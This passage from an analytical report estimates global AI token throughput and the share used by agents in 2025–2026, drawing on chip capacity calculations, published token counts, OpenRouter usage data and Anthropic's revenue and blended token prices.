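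Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on capacity. In its example, a rack produces 1,000 output tokens with an average context of 8,500 tokens each, and loading all that context takes about 0.5 milliseconds. With an average context of 154,000 tokens, loading would take about 9 milliseconds at peak bandwidth, or about 30 milliseconds at the 30% of peak that real systems reached. Arithmetic would probably take less time, so memory would be the limit. Each rack could then write about 33,000 tokens per second, and all 48,000 racks about 1.6 billion. That is three times Epoch AI's figure for 128,000-token inputs, even though the context is longer. Fixed delays and the minimum speed for each user would lower the 1.6 billion estimate, while speculative decoding would raise it.

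Including cached input, the same racks would process about 470 billion tokens per second, or 40 quadrillion a day. The simple formula assumes that a cached token needs as much arithmetic as a new one, so it would give that result only if utilization were about 70%, far outside the plausible range. Counting all tokens therefore makes the limit less sensitive to context length but very sensitive to caching.

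*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that cache rates differ widely between kinds of agent work, with rates of up to 99%. In the case study *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, a company that ran a model on its own servers achieved 86.4%. At that rate, the chips have to process almost 14 times as much new input as at 99%.

Waiting for the user is a major cause of lost caching. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues studied, the cache supplied 97.5% of input when a step followed a tool result, but 84.4% when it followed a user message. Providers delete stored context after a while to free up memory, and people often take longer than that to read, think and type. An agent that works without interruption therefore uses less computing power per token than one that keeps stopping for its user.

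Chips also need enough memory to hold the contexts of all the agents they serve, including those waiting for a tool to finish. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compares two servers running that model, one with B300 chips and one with B200 chips. The B300 server held about 43 million tokens of context in its fastest memory, and with 384 sessions running, 91% of the input was there. The B200 server has a third less memory but held only about half as much context, probably because the model's parameters take up the same space on both. With 196 sessions running, only 73% of the input was in its fastest memory, so it had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory. Epoch AI's calculation of bandwidth and arithmetic doesn't include this kind of loss.

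### Larger models, other chips and idle time

Kimi K2.6 is probably smaller than the models that do much of the world's agent work. It scores close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and well below GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI guesses is significantly larger. Newer open-weight models are also larger. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion in total, which Quilici and colleagues place in the same range as Anthropic's biggest models. If the typical model had 300 billion active parameters, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, each token would require about nine times as much arithmetic on the model's parameters as with Kimi K2.6. The maximum for short requests would then fall from 20 billion output tokens per second to roughly 2 billion.

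With long contexts, the design of a model's attention step can matter as much as its number of parameters. Kimi K2.6 compresses its stored context, and a model that didn't would have far more data to load. Some layers of Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, use a method whose memory needs don't grow with context. The designs of the leading closed models are not public, so their real limit for long contexts could be higher or lower than Kimi's.

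The other 60% of the world's AI computing power would multiply the limit by 2.5 if it performed as well as the GB200s and GB300s, but older chips don't, at least with large models. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* describes AA-AgentPerf as a benchmark of how many active agents a system can serve under realistic conditions. Daniel Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) reports 57.5 agents for each GB300 and 1.4 for each H200, a 41-fold difference, although the chips differ only about 2.5-fold in H100-equivalents. This is partly because large models leave older chips little memory for context, and the gap would probably be narrower with smaller models. Google's chips are harder to judge because SemiAnalysis had not yet included them in its agent benchmark as of August 2026.

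Other omissions make the estimate too high. Epoch AI counted chips sold, including many GB300s that would not yet have been installed at the end of 2025. It also assumed that every chip serves users, whereas OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and development.

Idle time lowers the real total further. The 5–30% utilization in the simple formula covers both the losses on busy chips and the hours when chips have too little work. The 2026 estimate already includes the losses on busy chips, so multiplying it by 5–30% would count them twice. It still needs a reduction for slack hours, but the evidence on how large that should be is poor. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* reports that organizations use an average of just 5% of the chip capacity they pay for, although one reached 49% on H200s. AI developers probably do better, because they are short of capacity.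 Anthropic has reduced usage quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to use its models at other times, which suggests that its chips are full for only part of the day.

### How fast the limit is rising

Epoch AI found that the total arithmetic capacity of AI chips was growing 3.4-fold a year and their total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. The slower of the two limits growth in the long run, and the calculated token capacity for a fixed model and context length grows about 3.4-fold a year at both short and long contexts. At that rate, the end-of-2025 capacities of 20 billion, 6 billion and 500 million output tokens per second would reach 68 billion, 20 billion and 1.7 billion a year later. Epoch AI's growth figures from November 2026 fall on either side of this rate, at 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power and 4.6-fold for its index of inference performance.

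Better software can raise the limit much faster, since it works on chips that are already installed. Quilici and colleagues describe a scheduling change that raised the output of DeepSeek V4 Pro by 141% but increased the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. In another test, keeping stored context in slower memory instead of recomputing it raised output by 82%. Nvidia reported that software improvements cut the cost per token of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to a fifth in two months. These gains apply to particular models and set-ups, so multiplying them would greatly overstate the overall improvement.

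The same caution applies to new chips. Nvidia claims that its Rubin systems produce up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB300s on agent work, but only at 160 tokens per second per user, several times the speed that Zhu and colleagues measured for Claude and Codex. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) compared the systems on single requests and found that Rubin had about a twofold advantage at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, rising to about fourfold at 200. The paper also showed how much the choice of baseline matters, since the cloud company CoreWeave had advertised a tenfold gain over GB200s by using 2025 results for the older chips, from before a year of software improvements.

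Smaller models also raise the limit, because at short contexts halving the active parameters roughly doubles the number of tokens. Kimi K2.6 needs far less hardware than the largest models of 2026, yet it is about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025. So capacity at a given level of ability has been growing faster than 3.4-fold a year. But developers can use the same gains to run larger models or longer contexts instead. If typical inputs grew from 25,000 to 128,000 uncached tokens during a year in which chip capacity rose 3.4-fold, the maximum output would fall from 6 billion tokens per second to 1.7 billion.

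## Published token counts and the share that agents use

Chip capacity gives only an upper limit on agent work. A few companies and Chinese official bodies publish counts of the tokens that models process, and analysts estimate world totals. These figures are hard to compare because each covers something different.

### The main counts

Google publishes two series. The first covers its model APIs, which customers' software uses to send requests to a model, and includes only Google's own models. Google (2025) reported 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), gave a figure of about 22 billion for July 2026, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported nearly 32 billion in October. Over the 1,440 minutes in a day, that comes to about 46 trillion tokens, if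 the figure is an average and not the rate at busy hours. Pichai also said that Google remained short of capacity, so the series measures how much the company could serve, which may be less than its customers wanted.

The second series covers all of Google's products, including the AI summaries that appear above search results. According to the investment site I/O Fund, the monthly total rose from 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024 to more than 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, or about 107 trillion a day. The APIs were processing 23 to 32 trillion a day around that time, roughly a quarter of the total, assuming the total includes them. The proportion was about the same in October 2025, when Pichai announced 1.3 quadrillion a month (quoted in Thompson 2026).

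OpenAI and Microsoft have released figures less often. The venture capital firm a16z reports that OpenAI's API averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, excluding ChatGPT. *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* (Tunguz, 2025) quotes an April 2025 statement that Microsoft's Foundry service had processed over 100 trillion tokens in a quarter, 50 trillion of them in the last month. That averages 1.6 trillion a day for the month but 1.1 trillion for the quarter. Tunguz converts the monthly figure to "1.7t tokens per month", which should read "per day". I/O Fund repeats the quarterly figure beside Google's for May 2026 and dates it only to Microsoft's "April earnings call", so a reader could easily mistake it for a current figure.

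The largest published count is China's. It reached 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, up from roughly 100 billion in early 2024, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion, up more than 1,000-fold* (2026). The "token calls" in that title are tokens processed, not requests. In August, TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reported more than 500 trillion a day for June.

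Two later reports give the same number. EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China's 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026) dates it to July and attributes it to Dowson Tong of the internet company Tencent. 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, put average daily use in June at about 500 trillion tokens, nearly four times the December 2025 level. Both reports came out in October, two months after TechNode's, so all three may rely on a single count.

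The Chinese figures are also hard to reconcile. If June usage was nearly four times December's, December usage was a little over 125 trillion tokens a day. Usage would then have grown by about a tenth between December and March and 3.6-fold between March and June. Usage may have surged, or the officials may have changed what they counted.

The September forecast in CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) makes the problem worse. At 500 trillion tokens a day, with no growth after June, the second half of the year alone would use 92 quadrillion. That would leave only 8 quadrillion of the forecast 100 quadrillion for the first half, or 44 trillion a day, which is less than a third of the March figure. The forecast must be based on a narrower count or older data.

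The most widely used estimates of global token usage come from Exponential View, a research and newsletter business. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited an Exponential View estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, about 440 trillion a day. A summary of Exponential View's *The State of the AI Economy* (2026), posted on an investment professionals' forum, gives more than 30 quadrillion a month, or 1,000 trillion a day. Both can be right if they refer to different periods. At the tenfold annual growth Epoch AI reports for this series, usage would rise from the lower figure to the higher one in just over four months.

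The table converts the main figures to trillions of tokens a day.

| Count | Date | Trillion tokens a day | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, model APIs | October 2025 | 10 | Customers' use of Google's own models |
| | July 2026 | 32 | |
| | October 2026 | 46 | |
| Google, all products | May 2025 | 16 | Includes search summaries |
| | May 2026 | 107 | |
| OpenAI, API | October 2025 | 8.6 | Excludes ChatGPT |
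| Microsoft, Foundry | Early 2025 | 1.6 | Models sold through one cloud service |
| China | March 2026 | 140 | National total |
| | June 2026 | 500 | National total, perhaps with a different scope |
| World, Exponential View | First half of 2026 | 440 | Estimate for all providers |
| | Mid-2026 | 1,000 | Estimate for all providers |

### Why the counts can't simply be added

Some tokens appear in several counts. Cloud companies sell access to other developers' models, so Amazon and Anthropic may both count the tokens from a request to Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. Customers sometimes publish totals too. Thompson lists a report that Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion Claude tokens in 30 days in the spring of 2026, about 2 trillion a day. Those tokens also belong in Anthropic's total, and in a cloud company's if Meta bought them through one. National totals also include company totals.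 Thompson estimates that Doubao, the Chinese company ByteDance's chatbot and model family, produced 15.75 trillion output tokens a day at the end of 2025. If output was a quarter of all its tokens, as Thompson usually assumes, Doubao processed 63 trillion a day, about half of China's total for December.

The companies may also count different classes of token. Their announcements don't break the totals down into input, cached and output tokens. This might matter little for chat, but 94.8% of the Claude Code tokens that Vartziotis and colleagues traced were cached. A provider that left out cached tokens would report about one-nineteenth as many tokens for that work as a provider that included them.

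Analysts who want to count only output tokens have to guess their share of the published total. Thompson takes words such as "processed" and "calls" to mean input plus output, and assigns a quarter to output. Epoch AI assumed one-ninth for Google. In the Claude Code and Codex sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, about one token in 295 was output, so Thompson's ratio would overstate the output of such agents more than 70-fold. Thompson's evidence for the ratio is also weak, because it compares an output figure from OpenAI with a total from Google, and the two companies' products are used very differently. Totals that include all input tokens are a safer starting point.

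Google's product total of 107 trillion tokens includes those used to write search summaries, which Pichai said in October 2025 had more than 2 billion users. To write a summary, a model reads several web pages and produces a few sentences, so the summaries add far more input than output. These tokens come from people searching the web, and few of them involve an agent. Using the 107 trillion in the core formula therefore requires a much lower agentic share than would suit Google's API traffic.

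China's total may include work that has little to do with agents. Xinhua's *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (2026) reports that in March China adopted an official word for token, *ciyuan*, as a standard unit for measuring and billing AI services, like the kilowatt-hour for electricity. It also describes users consuming tokens when they generate images and video. Generating a short video can use a great many tokens without any tool calls.

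Token counts also give the same weight to a token from a small model and one from a very large model. This is acceptable for estimating agent-hours, but it makes the counts difficult to compare with chip capacity. A world total of 1,000 trillion tokens a day is 11.6 billion a second, less than a thirteenth of the 156 billion a second in Epoch AI's capacity estimate for inputs of 25,000 tokens. The world total is therefore consistent with the capacity estimate, but so is a total several times larger.

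Google's 107 trillion tokens a day and China's 500 trillion can be added fairly safely, because Google offers few of its services in China and the two counts should overlap very little. They total about 600 trillion a day for mid-2026. The remaining 400 trillion of Exponential View's total is a plausible amount for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and everyone else. With China's March figure instead, the sum drops to about 250 trillion, so the uncertainty about China affects the world total more than any figures Google or OpenAI haven't published.

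### The agentic share on OpenRouter

None of these totals separates agents from other users. The best evidence on agents' share comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to hundreds of models through one account and passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) used OpenRouter's records to study whether agents reduce hiring. The records cover about two quadrillion tokens and more than 400 models from January 2025 to September 2026. Users paid for these tokens, so the data measure real requests instead of survey answers about AI use.

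For every response, OpenRouter records whether the model finished by calling an external tool, for example to query a database, run code or write a file. Borri and colleagues define agentic tokens as all the tokens associated with responses that end in such a call. These are some of their monthly totals:

| Month | All tokens (trillions) | Agentic tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
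| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| May 2025 | 9.9 | 1.5 | 15.4% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 5.6 | 21.5% |
| March 2026 | 76.9 | 38.9 | 50.6% |
| June 2026 | 188.3 | 120.2 | 63.8% |
| September 2026 (27 days) | 483.3 | 371.1 | 76.8% |

From June to September 2025, agents' share of tokens stayed between 8.2% and 8.7%. Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on September 29, and the share then rose every month for a year. Tokens from responses without a tool call also grew, from about 20 trillion to 112 trillion, but agentic tokens grew more than 200-fold. The timing suggests that better agents contributed to the rise, though many other models and tools also came out during that year.

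The series is less smooth than the monthly shares make it look. The share jumped to 15.4% in May 2025, then fell back to 8.5% in June because agentic tokens dropped by almost half. Weekly growth had a standard deviation of about 36%. The platform was still small, so one popular program or a few heavy users could have caused these swings. The later months also dominate any average because August and September 2026 contain nearly half of all the tokens in the data.

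### What a tool call misses and what it catches

The definition is easy to apply, but it misses some of agents' work. It leaves out the last response of every run, in which the model reports back without calling a tool. This hardly matters in a run of a hundred steps. In a run with three tool calls, though, the final response is one of four, and it probably uses more than a quarter of the tokens because the model processes the longest context to produce it. The definition would also miss agents whose software extracts commands from the model's ordinary text. If developers switched those agents to formal tool calls, the measured agentic share would rise even though the work hadn't changed.

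Counting tokens this way also overstates agent use, because it includes tool calls made outside any agent loop. For example, a chatbot may make a single call to look up the weather, or a program may use the tool format only to get a structured answer.

OpenRouter's own classification of requests offers a partial check. The company ran a classifier over about 0.1% of requests between June 14 and October 11, 2026, and sorted them by type of task:

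| Type of task | Share of requests | Share of tokens | Tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks, such as carrying out workflows and planning | 13.7% | 33.3% | 48,282 |
| Coding | 10.8% | 33.2% | 61,007 |
| Extracting and transforming data | 18.8% | 6.4% | 6,783 |
| Everything else | 56.7% | 27.1% | 9,477 |

Agent and coding tasks together used 66.5% of the tokens, close to the 71% that agents used from June through September by the tool-call definition. The agreement is reassuring but partly accidental, since the two methods sort requests differently. For example, someone who pastes in code and asks what is wrong with it has made a coding request without using an agent, while an agent that extracts data from files falls under data tasks. The last group also contains work that looks agentic, such as security audits, which average 47,000 tokens per request, and server management,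 which averages 70,000. Agent and coding requests use about as many.

The share depends heavily on whether coding counts as agent work. Counting only the requests that the classifier labels as agent tasks gives a share of 33.3%, less than half the share measured by tool calls. That is certainly too low, because the coding category includes typical agent work such as running commands, reading and writing files, and scanning whole code repositories. A share of 65–75% for OpenRouter in the summer of 2026 is reasonable under any definition that includes coding agents.

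OpenRouter's token counts for agent and coding requests almost certainly include cached input. The average step in Zhu and colleagues' sessions had roughly 6,600 uncached input tokens and 500 output tokens, about 7,100 in all, and OpenRouter's requests are seven to nine times as large. Converting OpenRouter's tokens into hours therefore requires an hourly rate that also includes cached input.

### Why the share of requests and users is much smaller

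Agents use most of OpenRouter's tokens but make a minority of its requests. In the classifier sample, agent and coding tasks made up only 24.5% of requests, because each used about six times as many tokens as the others. If agents use a share *s* of the tokens and each of their requests takes *k* times as many tokens as other requests, then

> agents' share of requests = (*s* ÷ *k*) ÷ (*s* ÷ *k* + 1 − *s*)

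With the 76.8% of September and the same ratio of about six, agents made some 35% of requests.

Request counts still overstate the number of tasks, since an agent may send a hundred requests to finish one job and a chatbot needs only one to answer a question. The same formula gives agents about 0.3% of tasks when it uses the ratio of 1,200 that Bai and colleagues found between agentic coding tasks and chats about code. This is an extreme case because many of OpenRouter's agents do lighter work than the coding tasks in that experiment. Still, a service could use three-quarters of its tokens on agents while nearly all its users only chat.

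The share of users who run agents could be smaller or larger than the share of tasks that agents do, depending on how many people run agents at least occasionally. Usage per person is extremely uneven. Meta's 60.2 trillion Claude tokens averaged about 700 million for the month for each of its roughly 85,000 employees. Thompson also lists a single OpenAI employee who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, about 850 times that average. Pichai reported that nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year, while more than 9 million developers were building with its models each month.

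Sorting and labeling text accounted for 26.5% of OpenRouter's sampled requests, more than any other task. Most of these requests probably came from programs working through long lists. Such requests are automatic but not agentic, so the agentic share doesn't measure how much AI use happens without people.

### How far OpenRouter represents the rest

Borri and colleagues put OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens at about 2%. *AI Premium*, an earlier paper by three of the same authors, gave the same percentage when the data held only 380 trillion tokens, a total that OpenRouter passed around April 2026. The 2% figure doesn't fit the other published counts well at either date. In June, OpenRouter processed 6.3 trillion tokens a day. If that was 2% of the world total, the world processed 314 trillion a day, less than China alone reportedly processed. Using Exponential View's world total of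 1,000 trillion a day, OpenRouter's share was 0.6%. By September, OpenRouter was processing about 18 trillion a day, which would be roughly 2% if usage elsewhere had barely grown since the middle of the year. Its share in the autumn was more likely between 1% and 2%.

OpenRouter's small sample may not resemble the whole, because its users chose it for particular reasons. They are mainly developers, more than 5 million of them in late 2025 according to a16z, and many want to switch between models or find the cheapest one. The market research company YipitData uses OpenRouter to study developers and startups, and tracks large companies separately through their spending on cloud services. Very large customers can deal directly with a model's developer. The Claude tokens that Meta's staff used in one month equaled two-thirds of all the tokens OpenRouter processed in April.

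OpenRouter's mix of models is also unusual. Open-weight models produced 69.4% of the tokens in its classifier sample, but Fortune (2026) reports that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp, a spending-management platform, use open-source or Chinese models. The first figure is a share of tokens and the second a share of businesses, but the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it. Closed models accounted for 27.1% of OpenRouter's tokens but 74.4% of its customers' spending, so OpenRouter resembles the rest of the market more in spending than in tokens.

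Borri and colleagues calculated weekly growth in agentic tokens separately for open-weight and closed models and found a correlation of just 0.04. A surge on OpenRouter, where open-weight models dominate, is therefore poor evidence of a surge at OpenAI or Anthropic, although agent use of both kinds of model could still follow the same trend over a year.

Some press reports may already be presenting OpenRouter's token counts as global totals. EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) gives weekly totals for late November of 165.94 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 13.94 trillion for American ones. Together they come to about 26 trillion a day, a twentieth of what China alone reportedly processed in June, so they can't be world totals. They are about the size expected for OpenRouter two months after Borri and colleagues' data ends,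 so they probably come from OpenRouter or a similar platform.

OpenRouter does look typical in its share of coding. Coding used half of the tokens that went to agent and coding tasks, close to software engineering's share of agent actions among Anthropic's customers. The units and dates differ, but the match is notable because the two companies serve very different customers. OpenRouter's coding requests are shorter, however, averaging 61,000 tokens, while the average context in the Claude Code and Codex sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied was about 154,000.

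OpenRouter's data omit two large groups of users, and these gaps bias the agentic share in opposite directions. Claude Code and Codex subscribers usually connect directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, and almost all of their tokens are agentic. Users of ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's search summaries are also missing, and most of their tokens are not agentic, although Pichai has said that people increasingly give the Gemini app multi-step tasks.

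Google's two series allow a rough estimate for a company with many consumers. API traffic is about a quarter of Google's tokens. If agents' share of that traffic matches OpenRouter's September figure of 76.8%, and agents use 5% of the remaining tokens, their overall share is 0.25 × 76.8% + 0.75 × 5%, or 23%. The 5% is a guess, but raising it to 15% would increase the result only to 30%. The share at a company like Anthropic, which sells mainly to developers and businesses, could easily be at OpenRouter's level or above.

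Agents' share of the world's tokens in the autumn of 2026 is probably between 23% and 77%. If so, a middle value of 40% is wrong by a factor of two at most. The range is this wide mainly because of China, which may process half of the world's tokens and whose published totals don't separate out the tokens that agents use. A Beijing official told Xinhua that token use was growing fastest in AI-generated content and in programming. Agents do much of the programming, but generating text, pictures and video may not involve an agent.

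## From revenue and prices to tokens

Anthropic publishes no count of the tokens its models process, but it does publish its revenue, and most of that comes from customers who pay by the token. Dividing revenue by price therefore gives an estimate:

> tokens = revenue from usage ÷ blended price

Companies report revenue precisely, so most of the uncertainty is in the price.

### How to compute a blended price

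The blended price weights the price of each class of token by that class's share of the total:

> blended price = cached share × cached price + uncached input share × input price + output share × output price

Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.7 are $5 per million input tokens, $25 per million output tokens and $0.50 per million cached tokens. SemiAnalysis estimated that the true blended price of agent tasks on this model was $0.99. In its own use of Claude Code, the model took in about 300 tokens for each one it wrote, and more than 90% of the input was cached. If the cached share was 91%, then for every output token there were 273 cached tokens and 27 uncached ones, and the price per million was

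> (273 × $0.50 + 27 × $5 + 1 × $25) ÷ 301 ≈ $0.99

Using the midpoint of the two headline prices, $15, would underestimate the number of tokens by a factor of 15. Thompson's usual assumption that a quarter of all tokens are output gives $10 if nothing is cached. That price may be about right for short chats, but it is ten times too high for SemiAnalysis' agents.

Estimates of output tokens alone can instead be too high. SemiAnalysis' total bill came to about $297 per million output tokens, because most of the money was spent on input. Dividing that bill by the output price of $25 per million would give about 12 times the actual number of output tokens.

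Caching was also very common in agent work outside software companies. *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI* (Rha, Chotrattanapituk and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that plan and run laboratory measurements of quantum materials. The whole project, including software development, used 2.75 billion cached tokens, 65 million uncached input tokens and 7 million output tokens. The table applies Opus 4.7's list prices to this project and to four records of coding work. Not all five used that model, so the last column shows only how the mix of tokens affects the price.

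| Recorded work | Cached | Uncached input | Output | Blended price per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company's coding (*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*) | 99.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% | $0.56 |
| Laboratory measurements (Rha and colleagues) | 97.5% | 2.3% | 0.2% | $0.66 |
| 43 developers' coding (Zhu and colleagues) | 95.4% | 4.2% | 0.3% | $0.77 |
| One engineer's coding (Vartziotis and colleagues) | 94.8% | 4.9% | 0.4% | $0.81 |
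| Bun rewrite (Sumner) | 91.6% | 7.5% | 0.9% | $1.05 |

An uncached input token costs ten times as much as a cached one, so small differences in caching have a large effect on the blended price. Each percentage point of tokens that moves from cached to uncached adds 4.5 cents, so a fall in the cached share from 99% to 88% would almost double the price.

Cached tokens are discounted because they require little computation. Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) warn in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* that energy estimates based on the nominal number of input tokens will be far too high. Spending estimates that charge every input token at full price will be too high for the same reason.

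Larger models cost more. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at $10 for input and $50 for output, twice the prices of Opus 4.7. If cached tokens again cost a tenth of the input price, the tokens in the Bun rewrite would cost $165,500 at these rates. Sumner put their value at around $165,000, so the project probably used a model at this price level. In that case, its blended price was about $2.10, nearly four times the lowest figure in the table.

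### Anthropic's third quarter

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, applying to sell shares to the public. An amendment a week later added results for July to September. Revenue for that quarter was $16,956 million, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company disclosed neither the number of tokens it processed nor its revenue per token, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*.

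At a blended price of $1 per million, the calculation is

> $17 billion ÷ $1 per million tokens = 17 quadrillion tokens

or about 185 trillion a day over the quarter's 92 days.

Some of that revenue came from subscriptions, which Anthropic does not sell by the token. *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, cites the filing as showing $13.064 billion from usage and $3.222 billion from subscriptions in the first half of 2026, or about 80% and 20%. If the third quarter had the same split, usage brought in $13.6 billion. Most of Anthropic's usage sales are by the token. The table shows the estimate, in trillions of tokens a day, at different prices.

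| Blended price per million | Usage revenue only | All revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $0.60 | 246 | 308 |
| $1 | 148 | 185 |
| $2 | 74 | 92 |
| $10 | 15 | 18 |

The bottom row would be realistic only if customers used Claude almost entirely for short chats. Some customers do use it that way, and their tokens cost far more than agents' tokens. Suppose that half of the usage revenue came from agents at $1 per million tokens and half from other requests at $10. Agents would then have used 6.8 quadrillion tokens and other requests 0.68 quadrillion, a total of about 81 trillion a day. That total is little more than half of the 148 trillion in the table, but agents' share of the tokens is still 91%, so the agentic share is easier to estimate than the total for a company like Anthropic.

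Other evidence makes the highest figures doubtful. Exponential View's estimate of global token use in mid-2026 comes to about 400 trillion tokens a day, excluding Google and China. Anthropic would account for almost half of that if it processed 185 trillion and more than three-quarters if it processed 308 trillion, which would leave little for OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. Even 185 trillion is four to six times the traffic Google reported for its model APIs between July and October. This may be because Anthropic's customers run far more agents than Google's, or because Google leaves cached tokens out of its count.

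Anthropic's computing costs provide another check. The research firm Sacra reports that the company spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, enough to rent 1 million to 3.4 million H100-equivalents, depending on the price. If 40% of them served customers, as in 2025, then 185 trillion tokens a day would mean 1,600 to 5,300 tokens per second for each H100-equivalent, including cached tokens. The chip-based calculation for Kimi K2.6, with long and mostly cached contexts, gives a maximum of roughly 55,000. A model that needed ten times as much computing power per token would have a maximum of 5,500. The estimate of 185 trillion is therefore possible even for such a model, but 308 trillion would not be if Anthropic paid the higher rental price.

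### Subscriptions, discounts and resale

A subscription has no fixed price per token. The engineer whose work Vartziotis and colleagues traced used about 430 million tokens a month. On a hypothetical $200-a-month plan, the engineer would pay $0.46 per million tokens, while a subscriber who used 20 million would pay $10. Providers can also change how many tokens a subscription buys without changing its price. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that it has changed its usage limits and may do so again.

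Leaving out subscriptions could therefore omit a large part of the total. At the same 20% share of revenue, they brought in about $3.4 billion in the third quarter. If heavy users lowered the average price to $0.30 per million tokens, that revenue would have bought 11 quadrillion tokens, compared with the 13.6 quadrillion that usage customers would have bought at $1 per million.

Subscriptions include Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, so they are not all consumer sales. 华尔街见闻 reports that Enterprise users without Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter. The top 5% of Enterprise users with Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500. If the first group paid $10 per million tokens for chat and the second paid $1 per million for agents, $75 would buy 7.5 million tokens and $1,500 would buy 1.5 billion. A 20-fold difference in spending could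 therefore correspond to a 200-fold difference in tokens, and agents' share of revenue may be far below their share of tokens.

Discounts also lower the price customers actually pay. Anthropic had about 250 customers who had each spent more than $10 million over the previous year, according to Rijo, and customers that large can usually negotiate. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If those five paid 30% less than list prices and everyone else paid in full, the true number of tokens would be 11% higher than an estimate from list prices. This error is small compared with the uncertainty about caching, unless discounts are much deeper or more widespread.

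Resale raises the question of whose revenue to use. About 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, which is called gross booking. In *Anthropic, First Read* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors found the same treatment in the filing. For some partner sales, OpenAI records only the portion it keeps, which is called net booking.

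Gross revenue is better for estimating tokens because customers pay the full price for them. If a cloud provider kept $20 of a customer's $100 payment, an analyst who divided the remaining $80 by the list price would miss a fifth of the tokens. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic charged the same prices, their reported revenues would give different token counts for identical sales. The companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their totals are even harder to compare.

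Free users bring in no revenue. Anthropic includes the cost of their computing power in its sales and marketing expenses, which totaled $3.808 billion in the first half of 2026. That total also covers advertising, staff and partner fees, so the cost of free use can't be separated out. Leaving out free use probably affects the estimate of total tokens more than the estimate of agentic tokens, since most free users are likely to be chatting.

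### Why revenue and tokens grow at different rates

Growth requires a similar correction:

> growth in tokens = growth in revenue ÷ change in blended price

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12.3 times what it was a year earlier ($1,382 million). If the blended price per token halved over that year, the number of tokens grew almost 25-fold.

The blended price can fall a lot even when list prices stay the same. Suppose that agents pay $0.80 per million tokens and other users pay $10. On OpenRouter, agents' share of tokens rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later. At these prices, this shift would reduce the blended price from $9.20 to $2.90. If Anthropic's customers had made the same shift, Anthropic's token volume would have grown about 39-fold. Its true growth was probably lower, because Claude Code had been available since February 2025 and agents must already have used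 a larger share of Anthropic's tokens than of OpenRouter's.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) reports a much faster fall in prices, about 13-fold a year, but it measures the cost of reaching a given benchmark score rather than the price per token. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

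The cost of a question is the number of tokens the model uses multiplied by the price per token. It can fall because a model uses fewer tokens to reason, because a smaller and cheaper model becomes good enough, or because a provider cuts its prices. Only the last two affect the price per token, and a smaller model affects revenue only if customers switch to it. Many of Anthropic's customers buy newer models instead. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, notes that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's current revenue.

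If Anthropic's prices fell 13-fold in a year, its revenue growth would imply that its tokens grew 160-fold. A blended price of $1 in the third quarter of 2026 would then have been $13 a year earlier. That is higher than the $10 that uncached chat costs at Opus 4.7's list prices, and hard to reconcile with a year in which many customers were already using Claude Code.

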